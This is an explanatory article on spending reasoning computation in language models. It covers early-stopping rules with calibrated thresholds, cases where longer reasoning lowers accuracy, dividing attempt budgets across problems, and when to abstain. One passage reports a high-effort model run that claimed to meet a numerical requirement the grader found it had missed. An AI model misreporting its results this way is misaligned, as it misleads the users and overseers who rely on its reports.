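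A second rule is to stop when a probe of the model's hidden states predicts that the current answer is right. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained such probes for three open models on difficult mathematics and science questions. They also trained probes to predict whether the model's current answer matches the one it would give after its full chain of thought. On new questions from the same collection, the probes cut thinking tokens by more than half for every model, and by up to 60%, with little loss of accuracy.

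In one example, the model first reached the right answer, 63, at step 38 of 48. The second kind of probe gave a 72% chance that this would be the final answer. This fell to 48% while the model rechecked its work, then rose to 98.5% at step 41, when the model arrived at 63 again. Stopping once the probability passed 70% would have saved ten steps, and waiting until it passed 90% would have saved seven.

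A third rule is to draw independent answers one at a time and stop when enough of them agree. Suppose a system is set to take a majority vote among five answers, and only two answers are possible. It can stop as soon as one of them has three votes, because the remaining votes can't change the result. With a pass rate of 90%, this takes 3.3 answers on average instead of five, or 34% fewer. With a pass rate of 50%, it takes 4.1, or 18% fewer. With a pass rate of 10%, it again takes 3.3, because the answers agree just as quickly when nearly all of them are wrong.

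### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

All three rules need a threshold. Wu and colleagues set theirs with a general statistical method called Learn then Test, which uses held-out questions for which the model has already written full chains of thought. The user chooses two numbers. The tolerance δ is the largest acceptable share of questions on which stopping early changes the answer. The error level ε is the acceptable probability of ending up with a threshold that exceeds that tolerance. With δ = 10%, ε = 5% and 100 held-out questions, the procedure is:

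1. Start with the strictest threshold. Replay each chain of thought and stop at the first step where the probe's score reaches the threshold.
2. Count the questions on which the answer at that step differs from the answer after the full chain.
3. Calculate how likely a count this low or lower would be if the true rate of changed answers were 10%. This is the p-value, P(Binomial(100, 10%) ≤ count).
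4. If the p-value is at most 5%, accept the threshold and try the next, looser one. Otherwise, use the last threshold that passed.

The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Changed answers out of 100 | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.0003 | Accept |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.002 | Accept |
| 0.85 | 4 | 0.024 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.117 | Reject, and use 0.85 |

Six changed answers out of 100 isn't strong evidence that the true rate is below 10%, because a threshold with a true rate of 10% would produce six or fewer 12% of the time by chance. Testing more questions makes the estimate more precise. With 450, the number Wu and colleagues used, a threshold could pass with up to 34 changed answers, or 7.6%.

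Testing many thresholds does not weaken the guarantee, because the order is fixed in advance. Consider the first threshold on the list whose true rate is above 10%. The procedure can only end with an unsafe threshold if it accepts this one, and the chance of that is at most 5%. (The paper's formulas contain two slips: they print ε instead of δ in the p-value, and they call a threshold valid when it fails the test. Their loss also depends on the probe's score, whereas the version above simply counts changed answers.)

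The guarantee covers the average over similar questions. At a 10% rate, early stopping could change 2.5% of answers on the easiest 80% of questions and 40% on the rest. The guarantee also compares the early answer with the model's own later answer, so a question the model gets wrong both times counts as a success. Wu and colleagues explain that a limit on wrong answers would be harder to guarantee, since a model may never solve some questions however long it thinks.

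The guarantee no longer applies if the new questions differ from the held-out ones. Wu and colleagues tried one model's probes on three standard benchmarks without recalibrating them. The largest saving was about 20%, and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the probes did no better than a fixed limit on tokens. The probes that predicted a stable answer mostly stayed within the chosen error rates, but those that predicted a correct answer were overconfident.

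### Trust, fall back or buy another step

A system may also have more than one answer it could submit. Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, built a controller that chooses whether to submit the current answer, submit a more conservative one, or take another step. They tested it in two settings with three open models. In the first, the system starts with four sampled answers to a mathematics problem and can sample up to 48 in total. The current answer is the one a verifier rates highest, and the conservative answer is the most common one. In the second, the system can revise a draft up to four times, and the conservative answer is an earlier version.

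The controller estimates each action's chance of success with a small formula, whose inputs include the verifier's score, its lead over the runner-up and the agreement among samples. For another step, this is the chance that the system will eventually succeed if it continues. Liang and Kawaguchi calibrate each estimate on held-out questions. The controller then subtracts a penalty for the computation used and another for situations in which past estimates were unreliable, and takes the action with the highest result.

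In the paper's main setting, using the whole budget carries the same penalty as losing two percentage points of success. The table compares the controller with the best fixed amount of computation.

| Setting | Success: fixed → controller | Share of full budget: fixed → controller | Success minus cost: fixed → controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling more answers | 72.3% → 72.6% | 78% → 55% | 70.7 → 71.5 |
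| Revising a draft | 68.1% → 68.4% | 63% → 53% | 66.8 → 67.3 |

The success rates are almost equal, so the controller's main benefit is that it uses less computation. When Liang and Kawaguchi set the penalty for computation to zero and retuned the controller, it did 0.3 points worse than the best fixed policy at sampling and 0.5 points better than always making four revisions. They also compared it with a standard reinforcement learning method, with four repetitions in each setting. The controller used less computation every time, but the difference in success minus the computation penalty could have been due to chance.

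The savings exclude the work of collecting training data, which they offset after roughly 3,000 to 20,000 questions. A new model, verifier or prompt requires refitting the controller.

### Confidence is not expected improvement

The stopping recursion asks how much another step would improve the result, whereas most practical rules ask how good the current answer is. Liang and Kawaguchi give a condition that shows the difference. Let A be the probability that the current answer is right, p the chance that another round repairs a wrong answer, and q the chance that it spoils a right one. Another round is worthwhile when

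(1 − A)p − Aq > cost.

Confidence estimates only A. The following imaginary cases show what a rule that stops at 80% confidence would miss.

| Case | Stated confidence | A | p | q | Change in success from one more round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong | 95% | 40% | 30% | 5% | +16 points |
| Unsure and stuck | 20% | 20% | 1% | 5% | −0.2 points |
| Unsure but making progress | 20% | 20% | 30% | 5% | +23 points |

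The rule stops in the first case, although another round would raise the success rate by 16 points, and continues in the second, where another round would not help. Better calibration would fix only the first mistake. The other two cases have the same confidence, which is already accurate, but the right decision is to stop in one and continue in the other, so no threshold on confidence alone can get both right.

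Liang and Kawaguchi measured how often each revision of a draft corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones. The first revision corrected 17% of wrong answers and spoiled 3% of right ones, raising success from 60.3% to 65.1%. The third corrected 10% and spoiled 6%, and because more answers were right by then, success fell from 68.1% to 67.3%. That fall is about three answers out of 360 (120 test questions for each of three models), and a fourth revision more than reversed it.

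A probe that predicts whether the answer will change fits the theory better, because thinking that can't change the answer has no value. Such a probe can also stop a model that is stuck. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it tended to shorten long chains of thought and attempts at problems that the model failed to solve even with its full budget. But it predicts only whether the answer will change, and the change may be for the worse.

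### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. The simplest is to count the fruits when given an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probabilities added to the prompt. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was Python code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The simple answer often appeared in its reasoning before the model went back to the distraction.

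Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Adding examples of students with their grades largely corrected this.

Some of the largest drops in accuracy are weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. Gema and colleagues either requested a certain amount of reasoning or sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter chains of reasoning with the longer ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the counting task fell from 70% to 30% only in the sampling test. A model may write more because it is already confused, in which case stopping sooner would not have prevented the error. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting tasks also dropped when the researchers requested longer reasoning, which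 is better evidence that the reasoning itself did harm. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high at every length.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem inside individual chains of thought. They gave five models questions about images and had them answer after every reasoning step. Many chains reached the right answer and then moved to a wrong one. Stopping each chain at its first right answer would have raised accuracy on every benchmark, by as much as 23 percentage points for one model.

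That figure overstates what a real stopping rule could gain, because it relies on an answer key to decide when to stop. Suppose a model switches between two answers in every chain and ends on the right one half the time. Stopping each chain at the right answer would give 100% accuracy, but without the key nobody could tell which answer to keep. Caldarella and colleagues also found that common early-stopping methods removed up to half of the redundant reasoning but did not reduce the loss of right answers.

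Newer models still sometimes score lower at higher effort settings, though many of the drops are small. In *Reveree* (2026), a test of software reverse engineering, Claude Opus solved 51.7% of a set of challenges at low effort, 48.3% at high and 44.8% at extra high. Those rates match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so each drop may reflect just one fewer challenge solved. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models can work out what words such as "this" refer to. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each became less accurate at one step up in effort, but GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 16% without reasoning to 94% at extra-high effort.

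Reconsidering an answer can also make it worse. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SciΠvot*, asked models to choose between an AI agent's research plan and a senior scientist's correction of it. Further deliberation could undo a correct choice, and reconsidering did not consistently improve the models' overall accuracy. The researchers had selected cases on which models' answers varied, so these results don't describe research decisions in general.

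On other tests, more effort helps a great deal or hardly at all. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of judgment in running experiments, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that medium and high effort kept GPT-5.4 nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 logical steps. At 2,048 steps, it still solved 94% of the problems at high effort, but only 65% of equivalent versions of those problems. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used visual puzzles that models fail because they don't extract the right details from the image. GPT-5.5 improved only from 2.4% to 10.6% at nearly a hundred times the cost, and Claude Fable 5 did not improve at 31 times the cost.

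These newer tests show that the highest effort setting is not always best, and that the effect of raising it depends on both the model and the task. They use different tasks from Gema and colleagues', so they don't show whether current models would still miscount the fruit.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested eight recent models on four benchmarks. On 89 terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high effort. Each task ran only once per setting, and in repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce. The increase in cost was much clearer, with extra-high effort costing 2.5 times as much as low effort on the terminal tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting.

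One proposal is to start at the lowest effort and move up only when a check shows that the answer is wrong. In tests, this matched or beat the highest setting for every model on every benchmark. That is expected, because the system keeps whatever a lower setting has solved and tries the highest setting last. More usefully, it also cost less for most of the proprietary models. The method depends on a reliable outside check. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported meeting a numerical requirement that the grader found it had missed, while the low-effort run passed.

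## Dividing a limited budget among several problems

A stopping rule for one problem compares the benefit of each further step with a fixed penalty. When several problems share a budget, each attempt at one uses up an attempt that could have gone to another. Easy problems need few attempts, which is a reason to give harder ones more. But if a problem is so hard that no number of attempts within the budget is likely to solve it, those attempts would do more good on other problems.

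Suppose attempts are independent and each succeeds with pass rate p. Attempt number k + 1 makes a difference only if the first k attempts fail and it succeeds, so it raises the chance of solving the problem by

p(1 − p)^k.

| Pass rate | First attempt adds | Second adds | Eleventh adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | almost nothing |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.0085 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0090 |

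After one planned attempt at each problem, a second attempt helps most on the middle problem. After ten, another attempt helps slightly more on the hard problem, because the middle one is probably solved by then. In general, after k attempts at every problem, the next attempt adds most to the chance of solving a problem with a pass rate of 1/(k + 1).

Each further attempt at a problem adds less than the one before. The best plan is therefore to hand out attempts one at a time, always to the problem where the next one adds most. With 12 attempts for the three problems above, the results are:

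| Plan | 90% problem | 30% problem | 1% problem | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Roughly in proportion to failure rate | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.79 |
| Best plan | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1.96 |

With 310 attempts, the best split changes to 4, 18 and 288. The hardest problem should get the most attempts only when the budget is large enough to give it a real chance of being solved.

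A formula shows the general shape. Let r = −ln(1 − p), so that k attempts all fail with probability e^(−rk). If k can take any value, the last bit of effort on every problem that gets any should add successes at the same rate λ, which the budget determines. Setting r e^(−rk) equal to λ gives

k = ln(r/λ) / r,

or zero if r is below λ. With λ = 0.01, problems with pass rates below about 1% get nothing. The number of attempts peaks at 37 for a pass rate of 2.7%, then falls to 22 at 10%, 10 at 30% and 2 at 90%. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, describes this shape as an inverted U and notes that it is closely related to a 1957 result by B. O. Koopman on dividing search effort.

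The rule applies to problems that an attempt either solves or doesn't. Problems with graded scores can behave differently, as in the route-planning problems that Bae studies in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (2026). If the avoidable part of a route's cost shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k attempts, a problem with four times as much to gain should get twice as many attempts. No problem is hopeless in this case, because more attempts always bring some improvement.

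### Buying enough attempts to reach a target

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, proposed giving each problem enough attempts to reach a target chance C of at least one success. That takes

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For a 99% target, this is 2 attempts at a pass rate of 90%, 7 at 50%, 44 at 10% and 459 at 1%. Park and colleagues capped the number at 64, so every problem with a pass rate below about 7% gets the maximum.

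The rule needs an estimate of p before the first attempt. Park and colleagues took it from a process reward model, a separate model that scores the steps of a solution and can also score a question with no solution yet. They found that these scores, which developers often read as probabilities of eventual success, were far too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the calibration error for one 7-billion-parameter model was 0.51.

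With these raw scores, the rule allotted barely more than one attempt per question on MATH-500. At a 99% target, one attempt is enough only if its chance of success is at least 99%, so the scorer must have predicted at least that chance for almost every question. It gave the same predictions for a model that solved 23% of the questions in one attempt as for a model that solved 80%, because its input doesn't identify the model answering.

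To recalibrate the scorer, Park and colleagues collected solutions to 500 training questions, cut them off after each step and had the model finish them several times from there. The share of correct finishes estimates the true chance of success at that point. They then retrained the scorer's output layer to give a low estimate as well as a middle one. The true chance should fall below the low estimate only 10% of the time, so when training the low estimate they penalised an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size.

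The rule uses the low estimate because using an average can result in too few attempts. Suppose a scorer can't distinguish questions with a pass rate of 50% from equally common ones with a pass rate of 5%. Using the average of 27.5% would give each question 15 attempts, which would solve only 54% of the harder questions.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, where the scorer also picks the final answer from the attempts.

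| Model | One attempt | 64 attempts | Rule with raw scores | Rule with recalibrated scores | Share of 64 attempts used after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |

On AIME, the recalibrated rule used more than 90% of the attempts for every model, so it saved little. Park and colleagues say that giving the hardest problems the maximum number of attempts is perhaps "erring on the side of optimism", and suggest that a system could instead decline to answer them or pass them to a stronger model.

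Their rule makes sense if every problem should have the same chance of success, but it isn't designed to solve as many problems as possible from a shared budget. In the example with three problems, a 95% target requires 2, 9 and 299 attempts. If only 12 attempts are available, capping each problem at five gives 2, 5 and 5, which solves 1.87 problems on average. This achieves 44% of the possible improvement over equal shares. With 310 attempts, the rule needs no cap and achieves 86% of the possible improvement.

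### How much of the possible gain such rules capture

Bae measured the same share on real problems, using collections in which models had attempted each problem hundreds or thousands of times. Bae gave every rule the nearly exact pass rates from these collections, so errors in estimating difficulty did not affect the results. The budget averaged 16 attempts per problem, and every problem got at least one.

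| Problems and model | Average pass rate | Largest possible gain over equal shares | Share captured by target rule | Share captured in proportion to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% | −1% |
| Competitive programming, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 points | 2% | 2% |
| Mathematics, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% | 6% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% | 40% |
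| Mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% | 61% |
| School mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% | 71% |

The target rule fails on hard collections because nearly every problem reaches the cap. With the 95% target that Bae used, any problem with a pass rate below 17% needs more than 16 attempts. If almost all the problems are that hard, the rule gives them all about the same number of attempts. The best plan would move attempts from the hopeless problems to the ones that are merely difficult.

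Whether a collection is hard in this sense depends on the number of attempts per problem multiplied by the average pass rate. In Bae's tests, the target rule captured at least half of the possible gain when this product was 4 or more, and at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less. No collection had a product between 1.5 and 4. Bae also surveyed 221 papers on dividing a language model's computation and found at least 13 that give the hardest problems the most attempts, including the one by Park and colleagues. In many of these 13, the budgets for the easier tests were large enough that favoring the hardest problems was nearly the best plan, so the reported gains are consistent with Bae's results.

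### Choosing the next problem after each result

If a verifier can check every answer, the system can adjust its plan as it goes. It can drop a problem once it is solved and lower its estimate of a problem's pass rate after each failure. If the system has no information that distinguishes the problems at the start, an unsolved problem with fewer failures always looks at least as promising as one with more, so the best policy is to try every problem once, then every unsolved problem a second time, and so on.

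To do better, the system needs information about the individual problems. Bae tested several policies that can use this information, including a Bayesian one called Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling starts with a prior over each problem's pass rate. Before every attempt, it draws one possible pass rate for each unsolved problem, tries the problem with the highest draw, and updates that problem's distribution with the result. Promising problems get most of the attempts, but a problem with an uncertain pass rate still gets some.

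Bae built informative priors from a related model's past results on the same problems. For example, if that model had rarely solved a problem, the prior was the distribution of the target model's pass rates on other problems the related model had rarely solved.

| Problems and model | Attempts per problem | Solved by taking turns | Change with uninformative prior | Change with past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
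| Mathematics, Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 14.1% | −0.2 points | +12.5 points |
| Mathematics, Pythia-6.9B | 16 | 18.6% | +0.3 points | +13.8 points |
| Competitive programming, Llama-3-8B | 16 | 5.5% | −0.1 points | +4.0 points |
| Formal proofs, Llama-3-8B | 16 | 40.0% | +0.2 points | +2.1 points |
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 64 | 90.3% | 0.0 points | −0.6 points |

For Pythia-1.4B, using past results raised the share of solved problems from 14% to 27%. Two other standard policies gained about as much on the hardest collections. Without past results, no policy beat taking turns by more than 0.3 points, a difference within the noise.

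Bae then added increasing amounts of noise to the past results. For Pythia-1.4B, Thompson sampling gained 12.2 points when the rank correlation between the prior and the true pass rates was 0.93. The gain fell to 4.2 points at a correlation of 0.67, to 0.6 points at 0.42, and to a small loss at 0.29.

Few substitutes for past results are good enough to guide how a budget is divided. Bae had Gemini and Claude judge the difficulty of 128 mathematics problems from their text alone. Their judgments correlated at about 0.8 with the pass rates of Llama-3-70B but at no more than 0.4 with those of the Pythia models. Using the judgments to divide the budget gained the Pythia models at most 1.7 points. Strong models can apparently tell which problems other strong models find hard, but the text of a problem doesn't show where a weak model will fail. Running a smaller model first to find the easier problems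 lost 1.7 to 4.2 points, because those runs used up part of the budget.

An imperfect prior can also reduce the number of problems solved when most of them are easy. In a test on newly generated answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taking turns solved 91% of the problems. Thompson sampling with a prior based on a larger model's past results solved 4.2 percentage points fewer, because the prior led it to withhold attempts from the few remaining hard problems. Blending this prior with the uninformative one removed the loss.

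The gain depends even more on the verifier. When Bae simulated a verifier that wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect answers, the gain for Pythia-1.4B fell from 11.1 points to 6.7. At 5%, it fell to 0.6. A wrongly accepted answer removes its problem from the list, and at the 5% rate a hopeless problem has a 56% chance of being removed within 16 attempts. Taking turns then also stops spending attempts on hopeless problems, but only because the verifier has wrongly marked them as solved. Wrongly rejecting 20% of correct answers did not reduce the gain, since the system could try again.

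Unit tests and proof checkers can usually keep false acceptances low enough, but most learned verifiers can't. On hard graduate-level science questions, nine reward models had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.52, which is about as good as guessing. On hard mathematics problems, the best one reached 0.76 and preserved roughly half of the gain.

Most of this evidence comes from replaying stored answers by open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the largest gains come from Pythia models that rarely solve anything. Bae doesn't claim gains of the same size for frontier reasoning models. The past results also have to cover the same problems, so the method suits a developer who repeatedly tests new models on a fixed set but not a service that receives new questions.

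In October 2026, OpenAI divided computation among about 4,000 open mathematics problems, using an unreleased model. It published progress on 372 of them, or 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of those were full solutions, and each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. That average covers only the published results, so it doesn't show how OpenAI divided its whole budget. Most published results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). A major partial result on the Riemann hypothesis came from outside the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computation. A modest effort on many problems is a reasonable start when nobody knows which ones the model can solve.

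### Models that divide their own budget

In all these methods, an outside program decides how many attempts each problem gets. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether reasoning models can divide a budget themselves. They gave mathematics exams to seven models: five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4. The exams had 5, 10 or 20 questions, and there were 50 exams of each length. Each model received all of an exam's questions and their point values at once, with a single token budget for its reasoning. It could work in any order, skip questions or return to them.

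Fan and colleagues measured effort by the amount of reasoning between mentions of question numbers. The table gives average correlations across the models. The effect of position excludes the effect of difficulty, and vice versa.

| Questions in exam | Effort and position | Effort and difficulty | Effort and point value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
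| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

The models put less effort into later questions, and this effect was stronger on longer exams. On 20-question exams, the open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average. Point values had little influence on how much effort models put into a question or the order in which they worked on the questions.

Answering exam questions in order until the tokens run out works fine if every question offers the same points for the same work. When questions differ, the order can affect the score, so Fan and colleagues compared each exam to a knapsack problem, in which one chooses items of different weights and values to fit a bag of limited capacity. The token budget is the capacity, a question's points are its value, and the tokens needed to solve it are its weight. A good simple strategy is to start with the questions that offer the most points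 per token. For example, a 5-point question that takes 1,000 tokens should come before a 12-point question that takes 6,000.

To estimate the weights, the researchers had each model answer every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens and recorded how many it used. They gave a question no value if the model got it wrong. On 10-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, they compared the questions each model worked on with an equal number of the questions worth the most points per token. The overlap was 59%, the same as choosing at random would give. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. The models also spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had gotten wrong when answering them separately.

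These estimates are rough, since failing a question once doesn't prove that a model can't answer it, and a model may use more tokens than it needs. The models also had to guess the weights, which Fan and colleagues could measure. But the models could see the point values and still made little use of them.

Changing the order of the questions gave more direct evidence. When the easiest questions carried the most points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower out of 100 if the hard questions came first. They still mostly worked from the top, even though the easy, high-scoring questions were at the bottom. The open models lost little or nothing on average, and some didn't follow the printed order.

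Telling the models to plan how to use their budget helped them reach more questions, but not focus on those worth more points. On 20-question exams, the open models' coverage rose from 40% to 54%, while the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Fan and colleagues note that other researchers have trained models to skip questions under a shared token limit.

Four of the models showed the same habits when they had to predict the output of short Python functions. In 20-question exams, they followed the printed order almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99, and the effort they spent on a question had almost no relation to its points. They also worked on only 21–23% of the questions, but this is weaker evidence of poor planning because the budget of 3,000 tokens was enough for only about three typical solutions.

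Fan and colleagues also compared the shared budget with putting each question in a separate prompt with an equal share of the tokens. On mathematics exams where harder questions carried more points, models averaged 2.6 points higher with the shared budget when there were five questions, about the same with ten, and 5 points lower with 20. With 20 questions, all seven models did better with equal shares, though part of that advantage may come from having only one question in each prompt.

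## When to give no answer

A system that stops working on a problem can submit its best guess or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. The better choice depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, submitting it is worth

p − (1 − p)L

on average. That is more than 0 when

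p > L/(1 + L).

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is zero, so any guess is better than none.

The rule works only if p is calibrated. With a penalty of 3, an overconfident model that assigns 80% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time will submit them and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

### Answer, abstain or think longer

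Suppose the probability of being right is 60% and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. Answering now has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. But the system could take another reasoning step, which deducts 0.05 points. In 40% of cases the step confirms the answer and raises its probability to 1. In the other 60% it lowers the probability to 1/3.

If the step confirms the answer, the system submits it and scores 1. Otherwise the system should abstain, because the current answer has a 1/3 probability of being correct and any other answer has at most 2/3, both below 75%. The expected score from thinking first is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.35 points. The gain comes entirely from the option to abstain after a bad result. A system that had to submit the same answer either way would have an expected score of −0.6 without the step and −0.65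 with it.

A penalty for errors can also make thinking more valuable. In the bet on 1,000,000,000,039, a wrong verdict had no penalty, and one Miller–Rabin test was worth 0.125 before subtracting anything for the computation. If a wrong verdict loses 3 points, the system should abstain before the test, because "composite" has only a 70% chance of being right. The test has a 52.5% chance of proving the number composite, which lets the system score a point. If the number passes, "prime" has only a 63% chance of being right, so the system still abstains. The test is now worth 0.525.

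The simplest case is a check that costs c points and shows for certain whether the current answer is right. The system then submits right answers and withholds wrong ones, so checking is worth p − c. That is better than abstaining at once if p is above c, and better than answering at once if p is below 1 − c/L. With a penalty of 3, the best choices are:

| Cost of the check | Abstain at once | Check first | Answer at once |
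|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 5% | 5% to 98% | above 98% |
| 0.30 | below 30% | 30% to 90% | above 90% |
| 0.60 | below 60% | 60% to 80% | above 80% |
| 0.75 or more | below 75% | never | above 75% |

The single threshold of 75% applies only when the check takes too much computation to use. When checking takes little computation, a system should rarely abstain without first doing some work.

### Three reasons to abstain

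Some questions can't be answered as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The system needs to think only until it notices that the weight is missing, and should then ask for it.

Other questions depend on a fact the system lacks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It is reasonable for a system to spend some effort trying to recall a fact, since thinking recovers some facts that a model has stored but can't immediately produce. If it still doesn't know the fact, it should search for it or abstain.

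Finally, the system may have all the information it needs but not have finished the work. DeepSeek-V3 also failed to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably gets such questions right by spelling out the word. This takes so little computation that the system should just do it. At the other extreme, Kalai and colleagues consider a request to decrypt a message that no feasible computation can decrypt. The right response there is "I don't know" from the start. Between these extremes, whether to keep working depends on the value of further computation.

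A system that confuses these cases may, for example, treat the dog's missing weight as an unfinished computation and keep reasoning until it invents a weight.

### Longer reasoning when there is an answer to find

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) found in *Is That Your Final Answer?* that longer reasoning improved decisions about when to abstain. They gave two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, 30 AIME problems and held each model to budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. They accepted an answer only if the probability of its tokens passed a threshold of 0%, 50% or 95%.

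As the budget grew, DeepSeek-R1's average confidence in its right answers rose, even though it was also finding more of them. With a penalty of 1, both models scored much better with the 95% threshold than when they answered every question. When they had to answer every question, the models improved about equally with longer reasoning, but with the 95% threshold and a large budget, DeepSeek-R1 did much better than the other model.

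At high thresholds, more thinking sometimes lowered accuracy on the questions a model answered. This can happen even when the model is improving. Suppose a model with a short budget answers 5 of the 30 problems and gets them all right. With a longer budget, it answers 14 and gets 12 right. Its accuracy on those answers falls from 100% to 86%, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its score rises from 5 to 10.

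It is somewhat surprising that token probability worked so well, since a chain of thought usually makes it a worse guide. It may have worked here because Jurayj and colleagues often cut the chain off before it reached a final answer. The experiment covers only 30 problems, and its scores don't account for how much thinking the model did.

### Longer reasoning when there is no answer to find

Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite pattern with questions a model should decline. AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and contains over 35,000 such questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. A model should abstain because:

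- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the model's information is out of date
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background leaves out something essential
- it is unclear what the user wants.

None of these is a solvable problem on which the model ran out of time.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions where the right response was to abstain, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, which their training had emphasised. The researchers also raised the token budget of s1.1, a close relative of the s1 model in the AIME experiment, from 512 to 4,096. Its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's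 o1 gave mixed results at different effort levels.

The models often gave definite answers after writing doubts in their chains of thought. Adding general instructions on when not to answer increased abstention in both kinds of model, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the instructions useful in practice but doubt that they fix the underlying problem.

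Later experiments support that doubt, because models often failed to abstain even with explicit permission. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open reasoning models competition problems with a flaw, such as a missing condition, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 abstained least often, on 17% of the problems, and Qwen3-14B most often, on 54%. Otherwise, the models either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

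Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed runs and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had reached the limit, the model could correctly abstain at an earlier point. Many models could also explain what was wrong with the problem, but the researchers had revealed that it had a flaw by asking why it was unanswerable. Probes of the hidden states are better evidence that the models had detected the flaw. By the end of the reasoning, most of these probes distinguished flawed problems from sound ones with over 80% accuracy.

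Two existing early-stopping methods helped, increasing abstention in 19 of 20 comparisons and leaving it unchanged in the other. But they sometimes cut off useful reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, one of them raised abstention from 17% to 36% but lowered accuracy on sound problems from 62% to 55%. Liu and colleagues' method, which steps in when the hidden states suggest that a problem is flawed, raised abstention to 61% and lowered accuracy on sound problems by only one percentage point.

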